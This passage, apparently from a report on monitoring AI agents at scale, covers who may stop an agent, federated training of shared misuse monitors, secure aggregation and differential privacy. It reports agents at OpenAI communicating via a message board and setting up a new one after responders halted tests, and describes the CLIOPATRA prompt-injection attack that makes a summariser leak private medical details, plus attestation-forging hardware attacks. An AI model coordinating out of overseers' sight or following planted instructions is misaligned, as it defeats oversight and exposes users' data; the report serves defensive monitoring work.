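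The Cooperative AI Foundation wants to fund research on tools for detecting collusion, tracing a failure to the agents that caused it, and limiting how fast agents can act. Such tools are still at an early stage for large populations of agents.

### Resilience and the authority to stop an agent

Decentralised monitoring protects against a total failure, but it doesn't automatically increase coverage. A central monitor that works 99% of the time misses an average of 100,000 of the example's 10 million daily sessions. Twenty local monitors with the same reliability also miss 100,000 on average, though they rarely all fail at once. If two monitors each check every session and fail independently, the average falls to 1,000, but the operator pays for monitoring twice. Two monitors that depend on the same cloud provider may fail together.

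Break-ins involve a similar trade-off. Suppose an attacker has a 2% chance of taking over any given monitor in a year. With one central monitor, the chance of losing all monitoring is 2%. With twenty local ones, the chance of losing at least one is 33%, but losing one would leave about 5% of the traffic unprotected. Local monitors are better if the main danger is a fleet-wide failure, but worse if an agent needs only a single unwatched place to do serious harm.

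Local monitors also have local knowledge, as national bank supervisors do. A hospital's monitor can recognise that an agent copying thousands of patient records at two in the morning is running the nightly backup, but it can't tell whether the same agent is also copying records at ten other hospitals.

Even within a single company, people can fail to combine what they know. OpenAI's staff traced the alert of 27 June to agents using the message board, but on-call staff advised that the test didn't have to stop. On 5 July, responders took the affected system offline after a second alert. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know about the board or understand what the messages meant. The tests resumed on 7 July, and agents set up a new board the next day. OpenAI is now developing tools to find and halt tests across the whole company, a move towards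 more central control.

Without a central monitor, organisations need a rule for who can stop an agent, and that rule determines how long stopping takes. Suppose twenty organisations each run a monitor, and each takes an hour on average to respond to an alert, with response times that vary widely. If any one of them can stop the agent, it stops after about three minutes. If a majority of 11 must agree, stopping it takes about 46 minutes, and an agent working at the average pace of Anthropic's agents would make about 35 more decisions in that time. If all twenty must agree, it takes 3.6 hours.

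Letting any monitor stop an agent is fast, but it lets one faulty or malicious monitor halt everyone's work. A sensible compromise is to let any monitor pause an agent for a short time and require a majority, or a person the organisations have named in advance, to extend the pause or shut the agent down. This suits an agent that writes reports better than one that controls a power station, where even a brief pause could do harm. The organisation that runs the machines must also agree beforehand to carry out the decision, because outsiders can't switch the agent off themselves.

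## How can organisations train a shared monitor without pooling their records?

Organisations that exchange alerts still depend on monitors that each trained alone. Suppose twenty companies split the running example's traffic equally, so that each has 500,000 sessions a day, five of them harmful. Each company then has 150 harmful sessions a month to learn from. If one harmful session in 100 uses a particular trick, such as hiding instructions in a calendar invitation, each company gets one or two examples of it a month, while the twenty together get about 30. The simplest way to train on all 30 would be to pool the sessions, but these may contain source code, client names and medical details that the companies aren't allowed to share.

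Federated learning would let the companies train one monitor on all 30 without pooling anything. Engineers call each participant a *client*, which can be a phone, a hospital or, in this case, a whole company.

### One round of training

As with the twenty banks described earlier, each company trains a copy of the same misuse classifier on its own labelled sessions, and a coordinating server averages the new parameters for the next round. Companies with more data count for more in the average. McMahan and colleagues developed this method, which *Federated Learning Architecture* (2026) describes as one of the field's most important building blocks. They called it Federated Averaging, or FedAvg. If company *k* trained on *n*ₖ sessions out of a total of *n* and ended up with parameters *w*ₖ, the new shared model is

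$$w = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_k$$

Suppose three companies have 600,000, 300,000 and 100,000 sessions, and training gives one parameter the values 0.50, 0.20 and 0.80. The new value is 0.6 × 0.50 + 0.3 × 0.20 + 0.1 × 0.80 = 0.44. The server repeats this for every parameter.

It may seem odd that averaging separately trained models gives a working one. The reason is easiest to see if each company takes only one training step. The company starts from the shared parameters *w*₀, computes the gradient *g*ₖ (the direction in which its errors grow fastest) and moves a small distance η the opposite way. The average is then

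$$\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\,(w_0 - \eta\, g_k) = w_0 - \eta \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, g_k$$

The right-hand side is exactly the step that training on the pooled sessions would produce. In practice, companies take many steps per round to communicate less often. Their copies of the monitor diverge as they do, so the average only approximates pooled training, and the approximation gets worse as the companies' data become less alike.

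Weighting by data size also favours companies with a lot of ordinary traffic. If the smallest of the three companies has most of the harmful sessions, its contribution still gets only a tenth of the weight in the average.

### Adding up updates without reading them

An update can reveal something about the sessions behind it, so the companies may not want the server to see each company's update. *Secure aggregation* is a cryptographic method that reveals only the sum of the updates.

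In one common version, each pair of companies agrees on a secret random number, which one company adds to its update and the other subtracts. Suppose companies A, B and C want to change a parameter by 4, −1 and 3. A and B agree on 57, A and C on 20, and B and C on 88.

| Company | True update | Masks | Sent to the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | +57 +20 | 81 |
| B | −1 | −57 +88 | 30 |
| C | 3 | −20 −88 | −105 |
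| Sum | 6 | 0 | 6 |

The server receives three meaningless numbers, but the masks cancel when it adds them, so the sum is correct. For a weighted average, each company multiplies its update by its number of sessions before adding the masks.

If C loses its connection before sending anything, the masks no longer cancel and the server gets 111 instead of 3. A and B can repair this by revealing the numbers they shared with C. But if C was only slow, its message may arrive after they reveal them, and the server could then remove the masks and read C's update. Practical systems therefore give each company a second, private mask, and the others help the server remove only one of the two kinds of mask for any company.

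Organisations can also encrypt their updates so that the server can add them without decrypting them. Japan's National Institute of Information and Communications Technology does this in its system for banks, according to its *DeepProtect Project*. The calculations can be slow. *Scalable and Verifiable Federated Learning for Cross-Institution Financial Fraud Detection* (2026) estimates that, with 1,000 clients, its own method would be about 34 times as fast as one well-known encryption scheme, though this figure is extrapolated from smaller tests. The method also recovered the total with 99% fidelity when 20% of clients dropped out.

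Secure aggregation still shows the server the sum of the updates, and if only two companies take part, each can subtract its own update from the sum to get the other's. It also prevents the server from checking individual updates, and *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) warns that aggregated updates can hide a malicious participant.

### Regional servers

With 1,000 clients instead of twenty, the volume of data becomes a problem for the server. If each client sends a 20 MB update, the server receives 20 GB per round, which takes 160 seconds on a connection of one gigabit per second.

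*Hierarchical federated learning* puts regional servers between the clients and the central server. With 50 regional servers, each receives 400 MB of updates from 20 clients and combines them into one 20 MB update. The central server then receives 1 GB, which takes eight seconds. Total traffic rises slightly, from 20 GB to 21 GB, but no single connection has to carry it all. The final average is the same as before, provided that each regional server also sends the number of sessions its update represents.

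Regional servers also make secure aggregation easier by reducing the number of client pairs that need a shared secret from 499,500 for a thousand clients in one group to 9,500 for 50 groups of 20. However, each regional server learns the total for just 20 clients, which hides an individual client less well than a total for 1,000.

An operator can reduce traffic further by having each region run several training rounds before it reports to the centre, but the regional models may then drift apart. This approach could suit harms that differ by region, such as fraud in a particular language.

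The size of the monitor probably matters more than the server layout. A 20 MB update holds about five million parameters at four bytes each. A language model with four billion parameters is about 8 GB at two bytes each, so 1,000 clients would send 8 TB a round. Companies can avoid most of this traffic by leaving the main model fixed and training only a small added part. An activation probe is smaller still, but companies can train one together only if they all use the same underlying model, because the activations of different models aren't comparable.

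### Slow and absent clients

The server can't wait for every client to reply. If each of 1,000 clients has a 99% chance of replying on time, all of them will reply on time in only about one round in 23,000. *Federated Learning Architecture* lists client sampling and asynchronous training among the remedies.

With client sampling, the server selects only some clients for each round, perhaps 100 of the 1,000, and goes ahead without those that miss the deadline. This works well if clients are late at random. But if hospitals usually miss the deadline because their machines are older, the classifier will learn little about misuse in hospitals, and its average score may hardly change.

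With asynchronous training, the server applies each update as it arrives, so slow clients still contribute. But a slow client may have started from a model that is several rounds old, and its update can undo some of the progress made since. Servers therefore usually give late updates less weight.

### When companies see different harms

Federated learning is most useful when each company has seen only some kinds of harm, but that is also when averaging works least well. *Privacy-Preserving Federated Fraud Detection in Payment Transactions with NVIDIA FLARE* (Roth, Tickoo and colleagues at NVIDIA, J.P. Morgan and other companies, 2026) tests this situation with five simulated banks. Each had 200,000 payments, of which 0.5–0.6% were fraudulent, and the mix of fraud types differed from bank to bank.

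The researchers measured performance with F1, the harmonic mean of recall and precision (the share of flags that are correct). A monitor scores well only if both are high. Models that the banks trained alone averaged 0.643. The federated model reached 0.903 after 20 rounds, with most of the gain in the first five, and a model trained on the pooled data reached 0.925. Much of the improvement came from kinds of fraud that were missing from a bank's own training data, on which the federated model scored above 0.94. Two averaging methods designed for clients whose data differ a lot were more elaborate than FedAvg but did no better.

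The researchers also tried differential privacy, which adds noise during training so that no single payment changes the model much. After 100 rounds, F1 was 0.920 without noise, 0.879 with a loose privacy guarantee (ε = 10) and 0.791 with a strict one (ε = 1).

These results come from favourable conditions. The banks were honest and equal in size, and the researchers generated both the payments and the frauds with fixed rules. J.P. Morgan writes in its summary that each institution trained on "its own data", which could suggest that the payments were real.

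An F1 of 0.9 also wouldn't carry over to the running example, where harm is more than 500 times rarer than payment fraud. If precision and recall are both 90% when 0.55% of payments are fraudulent, the false-positive rate is about 0.055%. At that rate, the same monitor would raise about 5,500 false flags and 90 true ones across the fleet's 10 million sessions, and its F1 would fall to about 0.03.

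### When companies disagree about harm

Companies can also label the same behaviour differently. A bank may label a request for attack code as misuse, while a security firm labels it as routine work. If both train the shared classifier, it gets contradictory examples and learns a compromise that may suit neither.

The companies will have some labelling mistakes in common. The cascade in the running example brings 85.5 of the 100 daily harmful sessions to a reviewer. The other 14 or 15 go into the training data as harmless, because nobody flagged them. Averaging over twenty companies corrects mistakes that differ from company to company, but not those they all make because their monitors are similar.

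Agreeing on definitions beforehand helps, and NICT's work with Japanese banks includes common criteria for fraud. The companies can also share a model but set their own thresholds, or combine the shared model with a local one. In a Japanese trial, such a hybrid found at least 80% of criminals' bank accounts, according to Univ Journal.

### A study of moderation on Mastodon

Zia, Raman and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborative Content Moderation in the Fediverse*, tested how much disagreement federated learning can tolerate. The Fediverse is a network of independently run social media servers whose users can follow each other across servers. Its largest platform is Mastodon, which resembles Twitter. Each server sets its own rules, and its administrator is often a volunteer with little time and no access to other servers' moderation data.

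The researchers collected 219,577 public posts from 50 Mastodon servers, half with more users than average and half with fewer. They set three tasks: finding harmful posts, finding posts by automated accounts, and deciding which posts need a content warning. Users supplied the labels for the last two tasks. The labels for harmful posts came from Perspective, a Google tool that scores text for insults, threats and similar qualities. It rated 7.5% of the posts harmful.

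Each server first trained its own classifier, starting from a language model with 172 million parameters. The researchers allowed only 128 labelled posts per task, about as many as they thought a volunteer could label. They then tested their collaborative system, FedMod, which has no central server. Once a day by default, each server picks the servers whose trending hashtags are most like its own, fetches their partly trained models and averages them with its own.

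The study reports macro-F1, the average of the F1 for harmful posts and the F1 for harmless ones.

| Task | Each server alone | With two random peers | With two similar peers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful posts | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Posts by automated accounts | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Content warnings | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.58 |

A classifier that labelled every post harmless would score about 0.48 on the first task, so 0.63 is weak and 0.71 is still far from reliable. The average also doesn't show how widely the results varied, with one server's own model scoring 0.76 on harmful posts and another's 0.36.

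Collaboration helped most when labels were few or inaccurate. Going from two peers to ten raised the score for harmful posts by 4% when each server had labelled 128 posts, and by 20% when each had labelled only 16. The researchers also reversed a quarter of the labels at random to imitate careless administrators. The scores of servers working alone then fell to about 0.55, while servers with two similar peers scored about 0.63, the same as a server working alone with correct labels.

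Moderate differences in policy did little damage. When half the servers labelled only severely harmful posts as harmful, the others' score fell by less than 3%, which could be due to chance. When a quarter of the servers reversed the definition, labelling harmless posts as harmful, the others' score fell by 8% but was still higher than if they had worked alone. When half the servers reversed it, collaboration was worse than working alone. Zia and colleagues call this test purposely unrealistic, but note that malicious servers could reverse their labels too.

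All the labels for harmful posts came from one tool, so the servers agreed with each other much more than real administrators would. The content-warning task, where posters applied their own standards, is a better guide to real disagreement, and it had the lowest scores. Nobody has yet deployed FedMod among administrators. The model is 714 MB, so a server with two peers would have to download about 1.4 GB for each exchange.

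### Trials among banks

Banks have gone further than anyone else in testing federated monitors on real records. Kanamori, Abe and colleagues (2022), in *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning for Detecting Fraudulent Financial Transactions in Japanese Banks*, report that five banks tried NICT's system on real transactions. The shared model detected frauds that a single bank's model missed. It also identified criminals' accounts before the banks froze them, about 20 to 50 weeks earlier according to Univ Journal. Warnings that early are valuable even if many are false, but neither source gives a false-positive rate.

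A later trial with four banks revealed a commercial obstacle. When the trial began, NICT expected small regional banks to be keen because they have too few fraud cases to train a model alone. More than two years later, software suppliers were offering ready-made AI monitoring services, and NICT turned to even smaller credit associations as its first customers. It planned to continue trials with them until the end of the 2026 financial year.

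South Korea may have the first such system in routine use. Asia Business Daily's *Financial Security Institute and Three Internet-Only Banks Join Forces* reports that KakaoBank, Toss Bank and K-Bank had jointly developed a model to detect voice phishing (phone scams) and would put it into operation in July 2026. The reported improvement is "up to 205%", so the typical gain is presumably smaller.

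Other results are more preliminary. Swift, which runs the messaging network that banks use for international payments, worked with 13 institutions to test a federated model on ten million artificial transactions. The model was twice as effective at spotting known frauds as one trained on a single institution's data, and Swift planned to use real transactions in a second phase (Swift, 2025). Flower's *Banking Circle* describes a bank that wanted its American money-laundering monitor to learn from European patterns without moving European records. Flower, which makes the federated learning software the bank used and has an interest in the result, reports that precision rose by 65% and recall by 25% in validation.

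Some organisations use the word "federated" loosely. According to The New Indian Express' *NPCI Launches Pilot AI Model to Detect Fraud* (2025), India's payments corporation began piloting a "federated AI model" with four banks. The article describes banks sharing insights from their own systems and comparing risk scores, which doesn't require joint training.

### Demonstrations for AI systems

There seems to be no public record of companies using federated learning to train a monitor for deployed AI agents. The closest published work is smaller in scale, and some of it is about monitoring something other than AI agents.

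*Privacy-Preserving Prompt Injection Detection for LLMs Using Federated Learning and Embedding-Based NLP* (2025) comes closest to training a shared monitor without pooling records. Prompt injection means hiding instructions in the material that an AI system reads. A detector trained across three clients performed almost identically to a centrally trained one, which classified all 102 test prompts correctly. Only 51 of those prompts were harmless, which is too few to rule out a false-positive rate above 5%. At 5%, the running example would produce 500,000 false flags a day.

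Mozilla.ai's *Federate Phishing Detection* describes a demonstration that detects phishing links. Its classifier reads a web address character by character, so it can catch tricks such as "paypa1.com", with the digit 1 in place of the letter l. Trained across ten clients for three rounds, it was 95.2% accurate, compared with 98.4% when trained centrally. The federated model made three times as many errors, but it had only three passes through the data while the central model had 20, so longer training might close some of the gap. All ten clients ran on one machine, and each had a random, balanced share of the addresses, whereas real users in different countries would receive different phishing links.

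Another demonstration tests guardrails, the checks that stop a language model from answering dangerous requests. In *Federated LLM Guardrails Benchmarking*, a developer known as aramasethu uses Flower to run the checks separately on prompts from health care, finance and law. The checks are simple searches for patterns in the text. Each client keeps its prompts and sends only its results, such as accuracy and the number of false alarms. The demonstration doesn't train anything, so it is federated analytics rather than federated learning. Each client has 20 prompts by default, so one mistake changes its accuracy by five percentage points.

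A similar-sounding proposal, *Can One Safety Loop Guard Them All?* (Veeraragavan and Nygård, 2025), instead has AI agents supervise federated computations, for example by stopping a job that has used up its privacy allowance. It doesn't monitor the agents themselves, and the paper presents a design without experiments.

### Simpler ways to share

Companies can often share what they have learned about misuse without training a model together.

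| What the companies share | What it catches best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Indicators, such as account numbers, web addresses or file hashes | The same attacker or tool turning up elsewhere | The attacker can change them |
| Synthetic examples of misuse | Known kinds of harm in new wording | Leaves out harms that nobody has described |
| A finished classifier | Whatever its maker trained it to detect | Doesn't learn from the recipients' records |
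| Federated updates | Patterns that are too rare or subtle for one company | Needs compatible models, labels and software |

Indicators are the quickest to use. If one bank finds a mule account, which criminals use to receive and pass on stolen money, the other nineteen can block it within minutes. A federated model would need new labels and another round of training, and might still not memorise one account number. In a separate experiment, Swift let banks check suspicious accounts with each other in real time while protecting the underlying data. *The evolution of fraud intelligence sharing* (Ciobanu, 2026) argues that sharing across banks is essential because an account flagged at one may already be active at three others. The article gives the views of an employee of a company that sells fraud-detection software, but British banks already use a joint system to trace networks of mule accounts.

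Synthetic examples suit misuse that people can describe but leaves no fixed trace. A company that discovers the calendar trick can write, or have a model write, a few hundred invented sessions that use it and send them to the other companies. Anthropic already trains its commercial classifiers on synthetic examples, so the method works at scale. However, it only covers misuse that a company has already noticed, and someone has to check that the examples don't copy details from real sessions.

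Sharing a finished classifier takes the least work for the organisations that receive it. An Indian central bank subsidiary built one called MuleHunter.AI, and 29 banks had adopted it by July 2026, according to TaxGuru's *Govt Deploys AI to Combat Digital Payment Frauds* (2026). That is more banks than took part in any of the federated trials described here. But one organisation must first have enough data to train the classifier. Servers in earlier Fediverse research also shared finished models, but Zia and colleagues point out that training those models took thousands of labelled posts and servers with enough resources. Distributing a classifier widely also makes it easier for an attacker to get a copy and practise evading it.

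The trials mostly compared federated learning with training alone, and sometimes with pooled data, but not with these alternatives. They may therefore overstate what a company would gain by choosing federated learning. Suppose a classifier trained alone catches 70 of the running example's 100 harmful sessions a day, one trained with shared synthetic examples catches 85, and a federated one catches 90, all with the same false-positive rate. The federated classifier catches 20 more sessions a day than the one trained alone, but only five more than the one trained with shared synthetic examples. The companies could measure the difference by testing all three classifiers on the same planted sessions before they build the federated system.

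## What can private statistics from a whole fleet show?

Companies deciding whether to build a shared classifier first need totals, such as how many sessions involve a particular kind of misuse and how many of those their current monitors catch. *Federated analytics* computes such statistics over data that many clients hold, without collecting the raw data for inspection. Federated learning produces a model instead, so if the twenty companies used it on the calendar trick, they would get a monitor that recognises the trick. With federated analytics, they would learn that about 30 sessions a month use the trick, provided that each company already had some way of recognising it.

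Google introduced federated analytics in 2020. Google Research's *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics* describes the traditional form, in which a phone keeps its raw data and answers each query with a short message containing only what the query needs. The server combines the messages immediately, and either deletes them afterwards or uses secure aggregation so that it never sees individual messages. Users can't inspect how the server does this, and Google designed its newer systems partly to let outsiders check.

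A total can also reveal something about one person. If an operator counts 41 harmful accounts on Monday and 42 on Tuesday, and the only change was one new account, anyone who knows about the new account can work out that it is harmful.

### Differential privacy

*Differential privacy* limits what a result can reveal about one person, usually by adding random noise to it. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, give the standard definition. Let *x* and *x*′ be two datasets that differ by one record. A procedure *M* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set *E* of possible results,

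$$\Pr[M(x) \in E] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(x') \in E] + \delta$$

A smaller ε means stronger privacy. The term δ is a small allowance for failure, and it is zero in the following example.

Suppose an operator asks a million devices whether a certain harm has occurred on them, and each device adds either 0 or 1 to the count. Before publishing the total, the operator adds a random whole number *z*, which it draws with probability

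$$\Pr[z] = \frac{1-e^{-\varepsilon}}{1+e^{-\varepsilon}}\; e^{-\varepsilon |z|}$$

Statisticians call this discrete Laplace noise. With ε = 1, it is zero 46% of the time, and its standard deviation is about 1.4. If the harm occurred on 1,000 devices, the published count will be between 997 and 1,003 about 97% of the time, which is accurate enough for almost any purpose. A harm on one device is much harder to tell from no harm at all:

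| Devices with the harm | Chance of publishing 0 or less | Chance of publishing 1 or more |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 27% |
| One | 27% | 73% |

A count of one or more is 2.7 (*e*^ε) times as likely if one device is affected as if none is. Someone who had put the chance of a single affected device at one in 1,000 could therefore raise it to at most about one in 370. The count also gives no information about which device it might be.

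The noise works this well only if somebody adds it once, after computing the total. If each device added noise of the same size to its own answer, the combined noise from a million devices would have a standard deviation of about 1,400, which is more than the 1,000 cases the operator wants to count. But adding noise to the total means that some machine has to handle the true answers, or at least their sum, and users need a reason to trust that machine.

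Repeated use weakens the protection. If the operator publishes a new count every day for 30 days, the values of ε add up to 30 and the noise averages out. A harm that stayed on one device would then give an average of about 1, with a standard error of 0.25. To keep the total at ε = 1, the operator would have to use ε = 1/30 each day, which would raise the noise's standard deviation to about 42. The operator could still see the harm on 1,000 devices, and each day's count would usually be within 9% of the true number.

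The noise must also be large enough to hide the most that one participant can add to the total. Suppose twenty companies each plant 200 harmful sessions and report how many their monitors caught. To hide any one company's result at ε = 1, the operator needs noise with a standard deviation of about 280. If the monitors caught 3,600 of the 4,000 sessions, the companies would learn that their overall recall is 90%, give or take seven percentage points. It is much easier to get both accuracy and privacy with a million phones than with twenty companies.

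### How Google's Recorder system works

Recorder is an app for Google's Pixel phones that transcribes and summarises speech. Its developers wanted to know what people record without being able to read the transcripts. In *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (30 October 2025), Lagzdin and Ramage announced a system that does this using a *trusted execution environment*, a hardware-isolated area of a computer that hides data from the machine's operator and can prove which code it runs. To provide this proof, known as attestation, the processor signs a fingerprint of the software with its own key.

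If a user has switched on a setting called "Improve for everyone", their phone encrypts some of their transcripts and attaches an access policy, which lists the programs that may process them and the privacy settings those programs must use. The data leave the phone, unlike in the traditional method. Before uploading them, the phone checks that the policy and the software that manages the keys both appear in a public log, so Google can't secretly give different phones different rules.

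The key-management software and the programs on the list run in trusted execution environments, and the software releases the decryption key only to those programs. One of them, a small language model called Gemma 3 4B, sorts each transcript into a category, such as a reminder or a business meeting. The system clears the model's memory before the next transcript. Another program counts the transcripts in each category and applies the noise. Google's analysts receive only the noisy totals, and the published example uses ε = 1 for each user.

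Analysts can keep changing the question they ask the model, because the noise added to the totals protects privacy whatever the question. Even if they asked whether a transcript mentions a particular person, each answer would add only a little to a noisy count. The system doesn't publish very rare categories. Tandon's *Towards Provably Private Insights into GenAI Use*, slides for a June 2026 talk, jokingly gives an encounter with aliens as an example of such a category.

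The key-management software also tracks which uploads analysts have already used, so they can't remove the noise by repeating the same question. Restarting the software to erase this record would also destroy the keys.

*Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) describes a less obvious way to leak data. Google's system has to limit how many categories one upload can count towards, and it sets the limit near the 83rd percentile of all uploads. If it used the exact percentile, an attacker could find out whether Alice's upload belongs only to a "normal" category or also to an "embarrassing" one. The attacker would mix her upload with 82 fake ones that have one category and 17 that have two. The limit would then be 1 if her upload has one category and 2 if it has both. The system therefore adds noise to this calculation too.

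Lagzdin and Ramage write that the guarantee covers a user, while Cheu and colleagues write that the system treats each upload separately. The two descriptions agree if each phone uploads only once in the period a statistic covers. If a phone uploaded ten times at ε = 1, its user would have a weaker guarantee of ε = 10.

Google has deployed this system, but at a modest scale. Its production runs use ordinary processors without AI accelerators and handle up to about 100,000 inputs in a batch, according to Tandon. The fleet in the running example would need 100 batches of that size a day, and an agent's session is often much longer than a voice memo. Support for faster chips and larger models is still in development.

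### What users still have to trust

Anyone can compare the public log with the published source code, but most users will depend on somebody else to do it. They also have to trust AMD, which makes the processors. Cheu and colleagues assume that AMD and Google don't collude. They add that outsiders can't verify that Google deletes the uploads on time, and that the system doesn't protect against *side channels*. These are indirect clues to the data, such as the length of an encrypted message, the time a program takes or the order in which it uses memory.

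Side channels are a practical problem on AMD's hardware. *SEV-Step* (2023) showed that someone who controls the host machine can run a protected system one instruction at a time, which makes side-channel clues much easier to collect. The researchers used this to attack the disk encryption of a protected Linux system.

In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) broke attestation itself on EPYC Milan, the first generation of AMD processors with this form of protection. These processors sign their reports with a key that depends on the version of their built-in software. AMD computes the keys by repeatedly applying a one-way function to a secret number in the chip, with fewer repetitions for newer versions. Someone who breaks into an old version can therefore work out the keys for even older versions, but not for newer ones.

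Shen and Qin extracted the secret number by running their own code on the chip's security processor, using a flaw that AMD had disclosed in 2021. They could then forge a report for any version, including a fully updated one. The attack requires full control of the host, which a data centre's operator has, but no physical access. A dishonest operator could use a forged report to make phones send their data to an unprotected machine.

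The effect on Google's system depends on which processors it uses. Lagzdin and Ramage had already limited their claims by mentioning "known weaknesses" in current hardware.

### One-message aggregation and Android SafetyCore

Google announced a second system on 27 May 2026 that depends less on the hardware. *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* (Gascón and Raykova, 2026) combines trusted execution environments with secure aggregation, so that no server program decrypts any individual's data, even inside the protected area. If an attack like Shen and Qin's succeeded, the encryption would still protect individual answers.

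Google's earlier secure aggregation required phones to stay online for several rounds of messages. In the new system, each phone sends one encrypted message. The server can add the messages without decrypting them. This also adds their encryption keys, so the key that decrypts the sum can't decrypt any single message. Small committees of phones hold the hints needed to decrypt the sum, which already includes the noise.

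Both researchers had helped develop a similar design, *Willow* (Bell-Clark, Gascón and colleagues, 2024). Its committee prepares before the collection starts and has nothing more to do until the end. The committee also has to check that the server added everything correctly, and this work grows in proportion to the number of phones. *WillowFold* (Hafezi, Abbaszadeh and colleagues, 2026) cuts the check to less than a second for eight million phones. It also closes a gap in Willow's security proof, so the cryptography needs outside scrutiny as much as the hardware does.

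Google plans to use the new system with SafetyCore, an Android service that supports safety features and helps protect users from unwanted content. SafetyCore's classifiers run on the phone, so their developers can't see what set off a warning or whether it was justified. The developers want to measure the classifiers' true-positive rate across many phones and adjust the thresholds. The announcement gives no results.

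Measuring that rate requires somebody to judge which warnings were right, not just count them. Developers could count how often users dismiss warnings. Suppose 5,000 of a million phones show a warning in a week and 1,500 users dismiss it. Even with noise of 1.4 on each count, the developers would learn that users reject 30% of warnings. They would easily notice if the share rose to 40% after an update or in one country. But some users dismiss correct warnings, and a phone has no record of harmful content that its classifier missed unless the user reports it. Such statistics would therefore measure false alarms better than recall.

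### Measuring how common a harm is

The monitor's errors usually distort a private count far more than the privacy noise does. In the running example, the first monitor flags 100,089 of the 10 million daily sessions, and privacy noise would change this count by one or two. If the number of harmful sessions doubled from 100 to 200, the monitor would raise only about 89 more flags. The number of false flags varies by about 315 from day to day by chance, so the operator probably wouldn't notice the doubling.

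An operator that knows the monitor's recall *r* and false-positive rate *f* can correct for its errors. If the monitor flags *F* of *N* sessions, the estimated base rate is

$$\hat b = \frac{F/N - f}{r - f}$$

With the running example's numbers, this gives the correct answer of 1 in 100,000. But if the operator believes the false-positive rate is 1% when it is really 1.001%, the estimate is more than double the true value, and nobody is likely to know the rate that precisely.

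Counting only the flags that pass the second tier works better. There are 1,086 of these a day, and there would be about 1,171 if harm doubled. Chance variation is only about 33, so the operator would probably notice the increase within a day or two. Common problems are easier still to detect, and if the misconduct that Zhang found in 2% of coding sessions doubled, even the first monitor's count would show it at once.

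Drift, meaning change over time, is easier to measure than the true level of misuse, because a constant false-positive rate affects every day equally. But a rise in flags could also mean that users have started a harmless new activity that the monitor mistakes for misuse. To find out, someone would have to read actual sessions, perhaps ones that users have agreed to share.

### Private summaries of chatbot use

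Counts like these need categories chosen in advance. Clio, Anthropic's system for grouping conversations by subject, can reveal unexpected categories, but it protects privacy mainly by discarding small clusters and instructing language models to leave out personal details. *CLIOPATRA* describes an attack on a local copy of Clio that used invented medical chats.

The attacker knows the target's age, gender and some symptoms, and wants to learn their disease. The attacker submits 49 chats that resemble the target's, so that all 50 form a cluster just big enough to avoid removal. The fake chats contain hidden instructions that make the summarising model repeat the target's private details. With Claude models and five known symptoms, the attacker learned the disease of 26% of targets when Clio analysed 1,000 chats and 2% when it analysed 100,000, and never named a wrong disease.

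Anthropic acknowledged the risk and is exploring better filters. In August 2026 it presented a pilot that lets outside researchers study how people use Claude, and the pilot's privacy audit failed to identify any users. According to *CLIOPATRA*, the audit did not consider an attacker who both inserts chats and reads the published summaries. One of the paper's authors, Peter Kairouz of Google, also helped develop Urania, Google's alternative to Clio.

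In December 2025, Knop and Liu presented Urania to a wider public in *A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use*. Urania first groups conversations with a noisy clustering method. It then picks a few keywords for each conversation, counts them within each cluster and adds noise to the counts. Finally, a language model summarizes each cluster from its most frequent keywords. This model never receives the conversations, so an instruction hidden in one chat can't make it repeat the details of another.

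Stronger privacy makes the summaries much less complete. Liu and colleagues compared Urania with a simplified version of Clio that has no formal guarantee:

| Setting | Total ε | Clusters | Topics also found by the simplified Clio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loosest | 17 | about 3,700 | 72% |
| Strictest | 5 | about 300 | 8% |

The totals are the sums of the values for each step. Even the strictest total gives weak privacy by the standard of the Recorder example, because *e*⁵ is about 150. The researchers couldn't tell which topics had disappeared, but noisy clustering probably loses small groups first, including rare kinds of misuse.

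Language models acting as judges preferred Urania's summaries to the simplified Clio's in 62–70% of comparisons, though they gave both systems less than 1.4 out of 5 on average. Knop and Liu also report an attack designed to detect whether a given conversation was in the data. Its AUC was 0.53 against Urania and 0.58 against the simplified Clio, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. The attack barely worked on either system, though Knop and Liu consider the difference evidence that Urania's protection is significantly stronger. Urania's mathematical guarantee is a better reason to prefer it than this result.

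Google has since used Urania on real conversations. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM* (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2.1 million conversations in which people made or edited images with Gemini. Urania sorted them into roughly 800 clusters, and a language model answered 21 yes-or-no questions about each conversation, such as whether the user wanted to remove an object from a picture.

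The total ε was at most 0.04, far stricter than in the earlier tests. Random sampling may explain part of the low value. If each conversation has a 2% chance of entering the analysis, a calculation with ε = 1 gives an overall ε of about 0.03.

A safety team could ask yes-or-no questions about misuse in the same way. But Tucker-Ray and colleagues left out clusters with fewer than 50 conversations. At the running example's base rate, 2.1 million conversations would include about 21 harmful ones, too few to appear in the results even if they all fell into the same cluster.

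### Searching for a single offender

An operator might try to find one offender by asking increasingly narrow questions. Suppose one device in a million is causing harm. With exact counts, the operator could ask how many harmful devices are in the first half of the list, keep halving whichever part contains the device, and find it after 20 questions. If the 20 answers must share a total of ε = 1, the noise on each has a standard deviation of about 28. The operator's chance of naming the right device is then about 1.6 in a million, compared with one in a million for a blind guess. Even with ε = 1 for every question, all 20 answers would be right only about once in 500 attempts.

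Better engineering can't change this, because any method that reliably identified the device would break the privacy guarantee. An operator who learns that 1,000 phones have a problem can retrain the classifier, change a threshold for everyone or warn all users, but needs a monitor with access to identifiable records to suspend one account or stop one agent. A monitor on the device can also warn the user itself, as SafetyCore does, without revealing to the operator who was warned.

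A company that monitors its own agents rarely has a reason to hide their identities from itself. For instance, a private count of the agents on the message board before the Hugging Face attack couldn't have shown which ones to stop. Private statistics are more useful when the records belong to users or other organisations that would not otherwise share them.

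## What can federated learning not deliver for safety?

Federated learning produces only a trained model, so, like a private count, it can't identify which agent an operator should stop. If the twenty companies from the earlier example build a shared monitor, each still has to run it on its own sessions, give someone the authority to act on the flags, and repair the damage when a flag comes too late.

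### Training a monitor is not running one

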